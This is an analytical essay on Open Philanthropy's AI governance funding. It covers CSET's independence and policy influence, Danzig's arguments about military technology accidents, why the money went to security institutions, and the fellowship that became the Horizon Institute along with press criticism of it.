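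CSET also has more competition than it did at the start. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said that one of CSET's founding goals was to show other think tanks a different way to work. She thought it had succeeded, and pointed to RAND's large programme on emerging technology and to the translations and data visualisations at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That is a good result for a funder trying to build a field, but it means CSET now has to explain to donors what it still does better.

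### How neutral was CSET?

CSET's *Funding Policy* states, "We do not advocate for policies but rather provide data and analysis to policymakers." Under the policy, publications may include a researcher's assessment of actions that would promote security interests, but CSET does not lobby for specific actions. Policymakers' questions and the staff's own ideas help set the research agenda.

In practice, CSET's researchers have recommended many policies. In February 2023, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong published a study of more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. CSET later said that President Biden's order restricting such investment reflected some of the report's recommendations. That year, a federal advisory committee on AI also highlighted CSET's recommendations on immigration. In 2025, three CSET analysts argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that Congress would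 "effectively shoot itself in the foot" if it adopted a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

CSET could fairly reply that these were the views of individual researchers, but the distinction is weak because CSET publishes their reports and quoted the article about Congress in its own annual report. Most readers would call the article advocacy, even if it was not lobbying.

Open Philanthropy had paid for "practical policy options" from the start, so it had reason to expect policy recommendations from CSET. Saif Khan, who studied chips at CSET and later worked on export controls in government, said in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* that before many people cared about the subject, CSET's researchers had time to put "policy ideas on the shelf for when the policy window opened". Open Philanthropy had not chosen those ideas, but it had paid capable people to study a subject for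 several years, and some of them naturally came to conclusions about what the government should do.

The choice of questions was not neutral either. A study of how the United States can stay competitive in AI assumes that it should. If CSET recommends letting more foreign AI researchers stay in the country, and Congress agrees, American AI development will probably go faster, and the field's veterans disagreed about whether that was good. So CSET took on policies that might do either good or harm overall, the same kind of uncertainty that had kept Open Philanthropy from funding campaigns. But CSET also studied accidents, testing and the harms AI systems were already causing, which fits the original worry about safety better.

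CSET has a better claim to be nonpartisan. Khan served in both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration. In 2025, one CSET researcher called parts of the Trump administration's AI plan "quite promising", while his colleagues criticised the proposed limit on state laws. A centre that took its positions from one party would be unlikely to do both.

CSET's independence from Open Philanthropy is harder to assess because Open Philanthropy supplied most of its funding. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) reported that most think tanks worldwide get 30% or less of their money from a single donor, and that only a fifth get 80% or more. CSET was in the second group. At the end of 2023, it listed Open Philanthropy's gifts at over $100 million and put every other donor in a band of $6 million or less. If each of those donors gave an amount within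 its band, Open Philanthropy had supplied between 82% and 96% of the total.

The same speaker argued that how a think tank is funded affects its autonomy more than who funds it, and that core funding leaves researchers freer than funding for short projects. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money for CSET was core funding, which paid for its general work over several years. Murdick said in 2021 that this let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

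There is also some evidence that CSET's staff felt free to criticize people in AI governance, a field Open Philanthropy had been paying to build. Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that policy discussion could "drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance".

A donor can influence a research center without dictating its conclusions. Open Philanthropy backed a director who shared its concerns, and it warned publicly that it would reconsider its support if he left. Anyone running CSET after that knew where most of the budget came from and what the donor cared about. CSET's funding policy requires staff to disclose outside interests that might conflict with their work, but it does not limit the share of the budget that one donor can provide.

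The newer donors reduce this dependence but create new conflicts of interest, because Google, Apple and Nvidia all have a commercial stake in policies that CSET studies. Nvidia gave less than $15,000 in 2025, too little to have much effect on what CSET writes about chip controls. Google.org's gift of at least $1 million is large enough to raise the question of whether it influences CSET's work.

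## Why did so much of the money go to security institutions?

Open Philanthropy gave one reason in its own name. It thought American security officials put too much faith in having better technology than anyone else, and it wanted them to worry more about accidents. In 2021 Muehlhauser, speaking only for himself, added that he expected such officials to make many of the most important decisions. Several other explanations fit the grants, including the standing of former officials in Washington and the chance to back Matheny, but the evidence for them ranges from strong hints to guesswork.

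Neither the page announcing the CSET grant nor the 2020 post compared security institutions with civil-liberties groups, regulators or other places the money could have gone. They show why Open Philanthropy liked security institutions, but not that it weighed them against the alternatives. The CSET grant also accounts for almost all of security institutions' 95% share of the money, so explaining that share mostly means explaining one grant.

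### Danzig's argument in *Technology Roulette*

Danzig, the former secretary of the navy, wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) for people who work in national security. He accepted that the United States should try to stay ahead of its potential adversaries, but argued that being ahead would not guarantee its safety.

Military superiority does not make accidents rarer. It is usually defended as a deterrent, since an enemy who expects to lose is less likely to attack, but deterrence only influences choices, and nobody chooses to have an accident. Danzig expected complex new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, and he predicted that the American security establishment would repeatedly lose control of what it had created.

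He also argued that success would make this worse. Rivals almost always acquire a new technology soon after somebody invents it, and they may care less about safety or have less to spend on it. Their systems then interact with American ones. The number of possible interactions can grow much faster than the number of participants. For example, three militaries make three pairs, while six make 15. A country that keeps inventing weapons may therefore become more likely both to win a war and to suffer an unintended disaster.

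Pentagon officials routinely reassured people that a human would always have the final say over lethal force. Danzig thought that having a "human in the loop" offered little benefit, and less as time went on. *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an interview with him on the defence news site Breaking Defense, explained the problem using both his examples and its own. Commanders now see most of a battle through screens, and if software has collected and sorted everything on those screens, they cannot independently check the software. If a program blamed Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, a person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

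Sometimes the person has too little time or training. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's computer wrongly classified a British jet as a hostile target. The operators did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The army then ordered Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and unintentionally switched it back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot.

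Danzig's example of failures compounding one another was the start of the First World War. The great powers had railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation, but had never used them together on such a scale. Whoever deployed an army first had an advantage, which put pressure on leaders to act before their rivals. Germany had a human in the loop, the Kaiser, but he could not change the plan. When he asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

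Testing will not catch all such problems either. A company can test a self-driving car on public roads, but as Danzig pointed out, a military cannot rehearse what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise it. Some military AI will first encounter important situations in combat.

Danzig wanted the military to move some of the effort it spends preparing for hostile acts to preparing for its own mistakes. He wanted engineers to design systems that fail less destructively and recover more easily, because adding safeguards after everyone depends on a technology is extremely expensive and may be impossible. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties. A virus or computer worm that escapes from a Chinese or Russian laboratory could do as much damage in America as at home. He told Breaking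 Defense that nuclear arms control had been laborious and imperfect but had still made the world safer, and that there were nine nuclear powers instead of the dozens many experts had expected in the 1960s. (Arms control may not deserve all the credit for that.)

The argument explains well how a country can gain superiority without becoming safer. It is less helpful on how much superiority a country should give up for safety, since Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risks. An official could accept the whole argument and still buy the same weapons while spending more on testing.

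Later work on military accidents has taken Danzig's concerns seriously. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how software contributes to such accidents and mentions several near-miss nuclear crises that computerised early-warning systems caused during the Cold War. Advisers to NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, raised a milder version of his point about human control. They thought keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on.

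### How the argument led to the grants

In August 2017, Open Philanthropy paid for Danzig to finish his manuscript, giving its "broad alignment" with his concerns as the main reason. When it cited the resulting report, *Technology Roulette*, in 2019 to explain the CSET grant, the citation was therefore not independent support for the view. But the earlier funding does show that Open Philanthropy did not invent the motive afterwards to justify CSET.

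On the CSET page, Open Philanthropy wrote that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make some of the most important risks from advanced AI much worse. If that is right, a funder most needs to persuade the people pursuing superiority. An arms-control group would already have agreed with Danzig, and it does not buy weapons. This explains why Open Philanthropy gave its largest governance grant to a community whose priorities it distrusted.

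In the 2020 post, Open Philanthropy also said it wanted governments to get better training and advice on issues relevant to transformative AI, "such as great power technology competition", and named CSET and the Wilson Center as examples. Security think tanks work on that subject all the time, while ethics centres and consumer groups seldom specialise in it.

Concern about accidents, like the interest in better testing, also suited a funder that could not tell which policies would help. This is an inference, since Open Philanthropy did not give this reason for choosing security institutions.

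Matheny shared this outlook. Danzig's report reproduced a list of questions Matheny asked at IARPA before starting a new programme. According to Breaking Defense, they included how long a rival country or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether researchers could develop defences first, whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if somebody stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the work. A funder hoping to reduce the danger of an arms race would have found few more sympathetic candidates inside the intelligence agencies.

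### Who would make the decisions?

Muehlhauser's 2021 essay contains his guess about who would make many of the most important decisions during an AI crunch time. He listed:

- technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places;
- leading AI companies with access to very large amounts of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon;
- perhaps a few important semiconductor companies, such as TSMC and ASML.

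The other places might include Britain, the European Union, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. He picked the last three for their strength in parts of the chip supply chain.

Muehlhauser's list is clear evidence of what he believed in 2021, but weaker evidence of why Open Philanthropy made its earlier grants, because he wrote it two and a half years after the CSET grant. He also put technology policymakers alongside security officials, and a technology policymaker could work on competition law or research funding without ever dealing with defence. If the list had determined the grants, Open Philanthropy would have had as much reason to seek influence at Google or a chip maker as at a Washington think tank.

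A similar belief was common among people close to Open Philanthropy by 2019. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued in *Working in US AI policy* (2019) that many more people should build expertise in the subject. It expected the American government to play a key role, directly or indirectly, in how people develop and use advanced AI. It feared that competing developers might neglect safety to get ahead, and thought governments could either encourage or prevent such a race. It described policy work as a high-risk, high-reward career and thought there was room for hundreds of people.

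80,000 Hours had spoken to senior officials, congressional staff and AI researchers, so its advice drew on more than conversations among effective altruists. But Open Philanthropy was one of its funders. The argument is also a much stronger case for working on American policy in general than for doing so at a security institution. It would also apply to working for a congressional committee that oversees consumer products, for example.

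The security part of the forecast depends on what AI turns out to resemble. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduced CSET's work by comparing AI to the computer that takes charge of America's nuclear weapons in the film *WarGames*, and to electricity, which transformed life in the United States and Britain between 1870 and 1950 because it helped with almost everything people did. If AI is like the computer in *WarGames*, defence officials will matter a great deal. If it is more like electricity, the important decisions may be spread among companies, courts, local governments and regulators, and a funder that concentrates on defence will miss many of them.

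It is probably somewhat like both. 80,000 Hours has since replaced its 2019 article with *The US AI policy landscape*, which still singles out five kinds of institution but warns that it is hard to predict "precisely when and where key AI policy decisions will happen". That uncertainty is a good reason to spread grants more widely than Open Philanthropy did, at least by dollar amount.

### Credibility, timing and other explanations

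Open Philanthropy said openly that it valued the credibility of particular people. It called Danzig "a particularly good person to spread this type of message" among security officials because of his experience in that field, and it praised Matheny in similar terms. It did not say that security institutions as a group had more credibility than others, although its choice of grantees implies that it thought so.

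Danzig's report is a small example of how credibility could win a hearing in the security establishment. According to CNAS's announcement, its launch in June 2018 featured a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a programme manager from IARPA and an office director from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But getting a hearing is easier than changing anyone's mind, and attending did not oblige any of these people to buy fewer weapons or test them longer.

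Security institutions probably received so much of the money because Matheny was available. Much of the case for CSET rested on him. This is an inference, because Open Philanthropy never said that it would have given $55 million to a different kind of institution under an equally suitable leader. But the other grants were small and went about equally to security institutions and everyone else, so if Matheny had stayed in government, few people would ask why Open Philanthropy was so interested in defence.

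There was also unmet demand for analysis. Toner recalled on ChinaTalk that when CSET's founders said they wanted a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security, people replied, "A whole organization? Like, four people?" This is an anecdote from someone who helped run CSET, but it fits Open Philanthropy's view that CSET would fill an important gap. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, recalled that funders used to laugh at the idea and that presidents now tweeted about the subject. A donor can make more difference by entering a neglected area early than by joining a crowded one. But AI was also neglected in most other areas of policy at the time, so neglect alone cannot explain the choice of security.

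The desire for support from both parties is a more doubtful explanation. National defence has supporters among Republicans and Democrats, and a think tank with former military and intelligence officials on its staff would be hard to dismiss as one party's project. The only related statement in the early documents is that CSET would be nonpartisan. The clearest statement came in 2025, when Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was crucial to preserve the prospect of bipartisan support for safety measures. They were describing Open Philanthropy's approach at that time, after AI had become much more political. Staff could reasonably have thought the same in 2019, but a principle published six years later cannot show that they did.

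Perhaps security officials were also more used to thinking about rare disasters. A deputy secretary whose department plans for nuclear war is less likely to dismiss a small chance of catastrophe than one who sets standards for household appliances. Officials were evidently willing to put numbers on such disasters in the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* discusses a 1957 report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, on how high a probability of accidental nuclear explosion was acceptable.

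They may not have acted on such numbers. Before the mid-1970s, American nuclear weapons lacked rigorous protection against fires and plane crashes, even though several accidents had come close to causing a detonation. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) concluded that "it seems doubtful" the Defense Department would give up complex technology that nobody could show to be safe, even in its most critical nuclear systems. Danzig worried about the same problem. If security officials had already been good at planning for accidents, Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to fund him.

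### Where else could the money have gone?

Open Philanthropy tried most of the other routes, usually with much less money. The table covers its AI governance grants up to December 2020. The last two columns are inferences, because Open Philanthropy did not publish a comparison.

| Route | Grants on the 2020 list | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-liberties groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2016 | Experience in challenging governments and companies | Less trust from defence officials |
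| Academic centres | Oxford, Yale, UCLA and others | Time for basic questions | Fewer links to people in government |
| Companies | OpenAI, 2017 | Direct contact with developers | Commercial pressure |
| International bodies | World Economic Forum, 2020 | Access to several countries | Little power to enforce anything |
| Consumer regulators | None | Legal powers over companies | Narrow responsibilities |

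The Electronic Frontier Foundation is the only online civil liberties group on the list. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of its grant had supported AI governance. The list shows no renewal of the grant, while the Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours and the Wilson Center all received further grants.

Civil-liberties groups could also offer advice on military AI. EFF's *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018) told the Defense Department and its foreign counterparts that they could improve the long-run odds of peace and stability, or quickly push the world in the opposite direction. EFF published it within a few months of Danzig's report, and both wanted militaries to be more careful. The difference was probably in who would listen to them. Danzig had run the navy, while EFF had spent much of its history opposing government surveillance. EFF would have been more persuasive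 to civil-rights lawyers or software engineers.

Academic centres received many grants, but most of the money went to research groups concerned with the long-term future and to scholars of law and politics. None of the recipients was a conventional ethics centre that studies fairness or privacy. This is a little surprising, because Muehlhauser's historical research had described how the early bioethics institutes came to influence courts and government commissions. One possible explanation is that bioethicists dealt with doctors and patients in one country at a time, whereas he expected the worst dangers from AI to involve competition between states.

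Companies received much more of the money than the number of grants suggests. If Muehlhauser's estimate of the governance share of OpenAI's grant is roughly right, OpenAI was the second-largest recipient after CSET. So Open Philanthropy funded two of the groups he later expected to matter most. But it had only one large investment in each, so the results depended heavily on how OpenAI and CSET developed.

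Funding international bodies would have fit Danzig's argument well, since he wanted rivals to cooperate on avoiding accidents. The closest thing to one on the list was the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders. A United Nations publication on military AI quoted the secretary-general's view that governments increasingly needed dialogue with civil society and the private sector as well as with one another. A philanthropist could have paid for some of that dialogue. But international talks move slowly and need the agreement of the governments whose rivalry is the problem, so people who could advise Washington might still have been the better investment.

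The clearest omission is consumer regulators, since no grant on the list was aimed mainly at the agencies that police unsafe products or dishonest business practices. As a private funder, Open Philanthropy couldn't simply fund these agencies' enforcement work, but it could have paid for outside research, training or a think tank, much as it did for national security. The agencies had experience of making companies recall dangerous products and tell the truth about what they sell, which would be useful if the main danger came from a company releasing an unsafe system. Karnofsky's early worry that regulation might be premature would have made them less appealing in 2016. By 2020 Muehlhauser was no longer leaning against regulation, yet the grants to security institutions continued.

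Open Philanthropy later gave much more to CNAS. Its grants for Danzig, Scharre and the working group on military AI had come to about $0.9 million. According to Open Philanthropy, it then made a three-year grant of $5.1 million for AI policy and governance, and Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million over three years. Together, these amounts are about 15 times the earlier total. Matheny had never worked at CNAS, so his availability can't explain this part of the spending. Open Philanthropy seems to have come to favor security think tanks for other reasons, perhaps because the first grants had gone well.

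### Did this strengthen the rivalry that Open Philanthropy feared?

Funding security institutions risked encouraging an arms race, because people who work on national security tend to see other countries as competitors. A think tank that wants the Pentagon's attention has to discuss what the Pentagon cares about, and staff who want government jobs have to be acceptable to the people already there. So money meant to make officials more cautious could instead pay for better advice on how to beat China. If the United States and China then hurried, each would have less time to make its systems safe, and Open Philanthropy would have helped cause the race it was trying to prevent.

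The people involved knew about part of this danger, since the CSET page named arms-race dynamics among the emergent effects of advanced AI. But Open Philanthropy did not list the possibility that CSET might encourage competition with other countries among its reservations about the grant, which included premature regulation. This omission is notable because so much of the case for the grant depended on Danzig's criticism of superiority.

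CNAS's record makes the worry reasonable. Brimley, FitzGerald and Sayler, who worked at CNAS, urged the United States in *Game Changers* (2013) to "redouble its focus on sustaining technological dominance". CNAS published Danzig's report in 2018, and three years later its *Crafting a U.S. National Technology Strategy* (2021) again recommended ways to protect America's position as the leading technological power. Danzig's report did not change the institution's general view. It would be odd to expect one report to do so, and Danzig himself had accepted superiority as a legitimate goal.

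CSET's work on computer chips is a harder case. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, Toner discussed how CSET's analysis had influenced US controls on selling certain semiconductor technology to China. She also thought the strategy had become muddled. Export controls might reduce the danger if they slow a less careful competitor or give everyone more time, but they might increase it if they make China more determined to build its own chips and less willing to cooperate on safety. CSET, a grantee, had helped bring about the policy before anyone had settled which effect was more likely.

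By 2025, Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen themselves thought it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". The funder may have absorbed this outlook from its grantees. But Berger and Oehlsen also wrote that Open Philanthropy had always expected intense economic and military competition over AI, and events since 2019 could have led them to the same view without CSET's influence.

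Other evidence points the other way. In April 2019, CNAS (2019) promoted an article which argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, because it would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published in a national security journal, made a similar case. It also pointed out that AI and robotics researchers had used the race metaphor in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. Both critics and supporters of military AI had made the phrase popular. Open Philanthropy's grant to CNAS for a working group with Russian and Chinese experts was meant to reduce the chance of conflict.

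Security institutions supplied arguments on both sides, but officials have stronger incentives to act on the arguments for competition. An official who secures money for a new weapon or a chip factory can point to the result, while one who prevents an accident usually cannot prove that it would have happened.

A defender of the grants would reply that these officials were going to make the decisions anyway, which is largely true. The 2013 CNAS report shows that people in Washington were promoting technological dominance before Open Philanthropy had spent anything on AI. Congress had created its commission on AI and national security before CSET opened, and the Defense Department had an AI strategy within a few weeks of the opening, so CSET could not have caused any of this. If the Pentagon was going to buy AI anyway, it was probably better for someone to tell it how often neural networks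 fail.

There is also a precedent for improving safety from inside. Engineers at Sandia spent years redesigning nuclear weapons so that a fire or a plane crash would be much less likely to set one off, which protesters outside the laboratory could not have done. Safer weapons did not end the arms race, however, so the example is encouraging about preventing accidents but offers little evidence about reducing rivalry.

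The reply also justifies funding security institutions better than it justifies funding so little else. Muehlhauser had more money than good projects to spend it on, so he could have funded a civil-liberties group without giving CSET less. Two million dollars for outside critics would have been less than 4% of the original CSET grant. Such groups could have objected publicly when officials used the rivalry with China to excuse careless deployment, which is hard to do for people who hope to work for those officials. They could also have spoken for people whom AI systems were already harming, for instance through surveillance or unfair decisions about jobs and loans.

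Open Philanthropy's priorities probably explain the omission better than an attachment to defence does. It noted in 2020 that few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, since the issues were speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizon. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen said they were typically sceptical of regulation that would not help with the worst risks, and often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. But Muehlhauser did not require security grantees to share the focus on transformative AI, as long as their work seemed likely to help. He could have applied the same test to a group that investigated faulty facial recognition, since both kinds of work might teach governments how to check whether a company's system does what the company claims.

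## How were people trained for and placed in government?

Think tanks could brief officials, but Open Philanthropy also wanted people it had supported to work alongside officials or take government jobs. It paid for scholarships in 2020 and announced a fellowship in 2021. The first 15 fellows went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in 2022. The consultants who ran the fellowship then set up a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the fellowship and is still recruiting.

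### From a career guide to a think tank

By 2022, a student who wanted to work on AI policy could get help from Open Philanthropy or its grantees at nearly every stage. She might start with 80,000 Hours' 2019 guide to American AI policy, then win a scholarship, take a master's degree, spend two years at CSET, and take a fellowship in a government office that might later hire her. Probably few people took all these steps in this order.

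The scholarships were the least structured part of this effort. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* reproduces the grant page, which describes flexible support for people to "pursue and explore" careers in AI policy. Muehlhauser investigated the applications himself, and some applicants were still waiting to hear from graduate schools when the page was published. Because the money was also for exploring a career, recipients could decide against government without breaking a promise.

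One of CSET's goals was to prepare people for policy jobs, and Matheny, Buchanan and Khan all went from there into government. Matheny had already run IARPA and could probably have had a senior post without CSET, so his move doesn't show that CSET trained people for such work. Khan is a better example, since he developed his ideas on chip policy there.

### The Technology Policy Fellowship

Open Philanthropy took applications until September 15, 2021, from people interested in AI, biosecurity or related technologies. They did not need experience in policy. They did need permission to work in the United States, because Open Philanthropy could not sponsor visas, and it warned that people who were not citizens might be ineligible for jobs requiring a security clearance. The fellowship had three tracks, with two levels of seniority in the think-tank track:

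| Placement | Expected background | Training | Time to find a host | First term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Several years of work and demonstrated expertise | Eight weeks, part-time | Two months | 12 months |
| Congress | Several years of work and demonstrated expertise | Three weeks, full-time | Three weeks | 12 months |
| Think tank, fellow | Several years of research, preferably a doctorate | Eight weeks, part-time | Two months | 12 months |
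| Think tank, junior fellow | A recent bachelor's or master's degree | Eight weeks, part-time | Two months | 6 months |

The part-time training took about seven hours a week online, plus a weekend in Washington, so people could do it while keeping their jobs. It taught them how to write for officials and brief them, and how the relevant institutions worked. Congressional fellows had to move to Washington before training, so they were paid from the start of it. Fellows could renew once if they, their host and Open Philanthropy all agreed.

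The programme then helped each person list possible hosts, coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers. The hosts made the final choice. Anyone who could not find a host in time had to leave.

Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required or preferred. Either way, fellows worked full-time for their hosts on salaries funded from outside.

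Open Philanthropy modelled its fellowship on existing programmes. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy expected its fellows to have similar training, host offices and events for each year's group. It also placed fellows in think tanks, while TechCongress and AAAS placed people only in government.

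The other difference was whom it chose. Open Philanthropy told prospective applicants in 2021 that it would look for people whose interests fitted well enough with its longtermist priorities, and was particularly keen on those who shared its focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. It asked candidates on the application form how their plans aligned with its goals. Open Philanthropy also gave weight to social skills, reasoning that a newcomer can learn how congressional committees work but can't easily change personality.

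This was stricter than its approach to most governance grants, which did not depend on sympathy with longtermism. Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a funder can agree on a report's subject with a think tank but cannot tell a Senate aide what to work on. If it cares about the result, it has to choose someone whose judgement it trusts. Open Philanthropy had relied on Matheny's judgement at CSET in much the same way.

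Applicants were also asked on the form for one specific policy idea that the American government "should pursue today", and why it would help. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own goals, but such essays are a normal way to test whether someone can argue for a policy, and nothing suggests that it planned to promote the answers.

### The first class of 15

Ten of the first 15 fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity, according to biographies Open Philanthropy published in 2022. Of the 15, ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Only three of the ten AI fellows worked in government itself. Lisa Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Julia Pan joined the staff of a Senate subcommittee on space and science, and Max Katz joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico.

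The programme was designed for recruits like Katz. He had a doctorate in physics and had worked at Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. He handled technology and energy for Senator Heinrich and supported the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI.

Some of the others had already spent time at institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. Di Cooke had held a research fellowship at GovAI, Jassi Pannu had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Krystal Jackson had been a fellow at CSET, where she now returned. But the class also included people from other backgrounds. Jess Rogers was a lawyer who specialised in nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and Joseph Keller had represented American psychologists in Congress.

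Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of this cohort at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow. Salaries were lower than that, because the total includes grants to some of the hosts and the programme's running costs. The total was about 5% of the first grant to CSET.

### How the fellowship became Horizon

Open Philanthropy expected from the start to want more fellowships like this one, but it was unsure whether it could find people to run them. The work took a lot of time and required someone who knew both Washington and Open Philanthropy's priorities, and few people did. Handing the programme to a separate organisation was a sensible solution.

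The consultants who had helped run the first round set up Horizon. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy profiled it in November 2023, Horizon was a year old and was placing people in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks for one or two years. Most of the people it placed had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space.

Horizon's staff also had links to CSET, Open Philanthropy's largest governance grantee. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot now leads Horizon with Joan Gass.

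The newspaper also reported $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The $2.9 million probably funded the 2022 cohort, since it is very close to the cohort's cost, and if so, much of it went to fellows and their hosts. The separation gave Horizon its own staff and legal existence, but the $11.8 million shows that it still had little financial independence from Moskovitz and Tuna.

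### Do the fellows stay?

Horizon reports high placement and retention. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for the group that applied by August 2025, gives a placement rate of 100%. Founders Pledge's undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counts more than 50 placements and says every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service.

The placement rate may be less impressive than it looks. Under the 2021 rules, people officially became fellows only once they had found a host, and those who didn't find one left the programme. If Horizon counts fellows the same way, its rate is 100% by definition. The share of people starting the training who end up with a placement would be more useful.

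The retention figure was also early. Founders Pledge said it was too soon to judge the effect on careers, though the fellows it interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service and that they planned to stay. TechCongress has a longer record, and its founder, Travis Moore, said that two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or non-profits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon's share will probably fall towards a similar level over time.

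Even if every fellow stayed in government, that would not show that the fellowship had achieved what Open Philanthropy wanted. A former fellow who spends 20 years improving rural broadband is serving the public, but is no longer working on what the fellowship was funded to support. In 2021 Open Philanthropy expected some fellows to find that government did not suit them and to move to technology companies or effective altruist organisations. It considered this a reasonable outcome because they would bring a better understanding of how policy is made.

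Fellows seem to learn things in an office that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere. Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed with the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call that she had arrived knowing only what she saw in the news. She found that a member's leadership position, committee and years of service counted for more than good ideas. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Another TechCongress fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, had been briefing congressional staff for a non-profit and said it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked in Congress.

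### What Politico reported in 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. The story presented them as part of a network that was steering the government's attention towards the danger of human extinction. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

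Politico reported that fellows had gone to the offices of Heinrich and two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, according to a summary by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. All three senators were working with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on AI legislation. Current and former fellows had also gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and to committees with a large role in AI policy.

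This was less hidden than "covertly" suggests. Open Philanthropy had published the names, hosts and total cost of the first class, and Horizon had announced that summer that its 2023 fellows were starting work. But a notice on a funder's website is weak disclosure, because someone meeting a senator's aide about an AI bill has no particular reason to look up who pays the aide's salary.

Politico also pointed to ties with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Karnofsky had sat on its board. A Horizon fellow placed with Senator Richard Blumenthal had recently worked at OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

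Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico why these ties might matter. She thought Open Philanthropy was promoting a licensing system for advanced AI, which only a few large companies could afford to comply with. The New American, a conservative outlet, quoted her as saying that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". This is a serious argument against licensing, but it would count against the fellowship only if fellows were promoting licensing or were chosen because they would.

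Some AI researchers also complained to Politico that talk of extinction distracted officials from harms that AI was already causing. Congressional staff have limited time, so this could happen even if every fellow were honest. The first class of fellows offers some evidence against the complaint. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, where he joined a project on equity in government technology. Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. But these were two fellows in one year, both at think tanks, and Politico was mainly concerned with the people who joined government offices afterwards.

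### How Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves, and that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

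That fits the fellows Horizon recruited on its own. It is harder to reconcile with the first round, for which Open Philanthropy invited applications in its own name, set the criteria, asked about alignment with its goals and reserved a say over renewals. Levine may have meant that the consultants did the daily work of selecting and training people, which seems likely, but they were still applying criteria that Open Philanthropy had announced.

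Horizon has described its purpose differently, telling the Washington Examiner that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation decides what each fellow works on. It has also said that it does not screen applicants for ideology. If so, it dropped the original fellowship's preference for people who shared Open Philanthropy's outlook, one of the main differences between that fellowship and TechCongress. Applicants may still lean towards that outlook because effective altruist websites advertise the programme.

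The newspaper found some support for Horizon's account. A person close to the institute said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. But two profiles on Horizon's site mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists favour, and both fellows received offers to stay in government.

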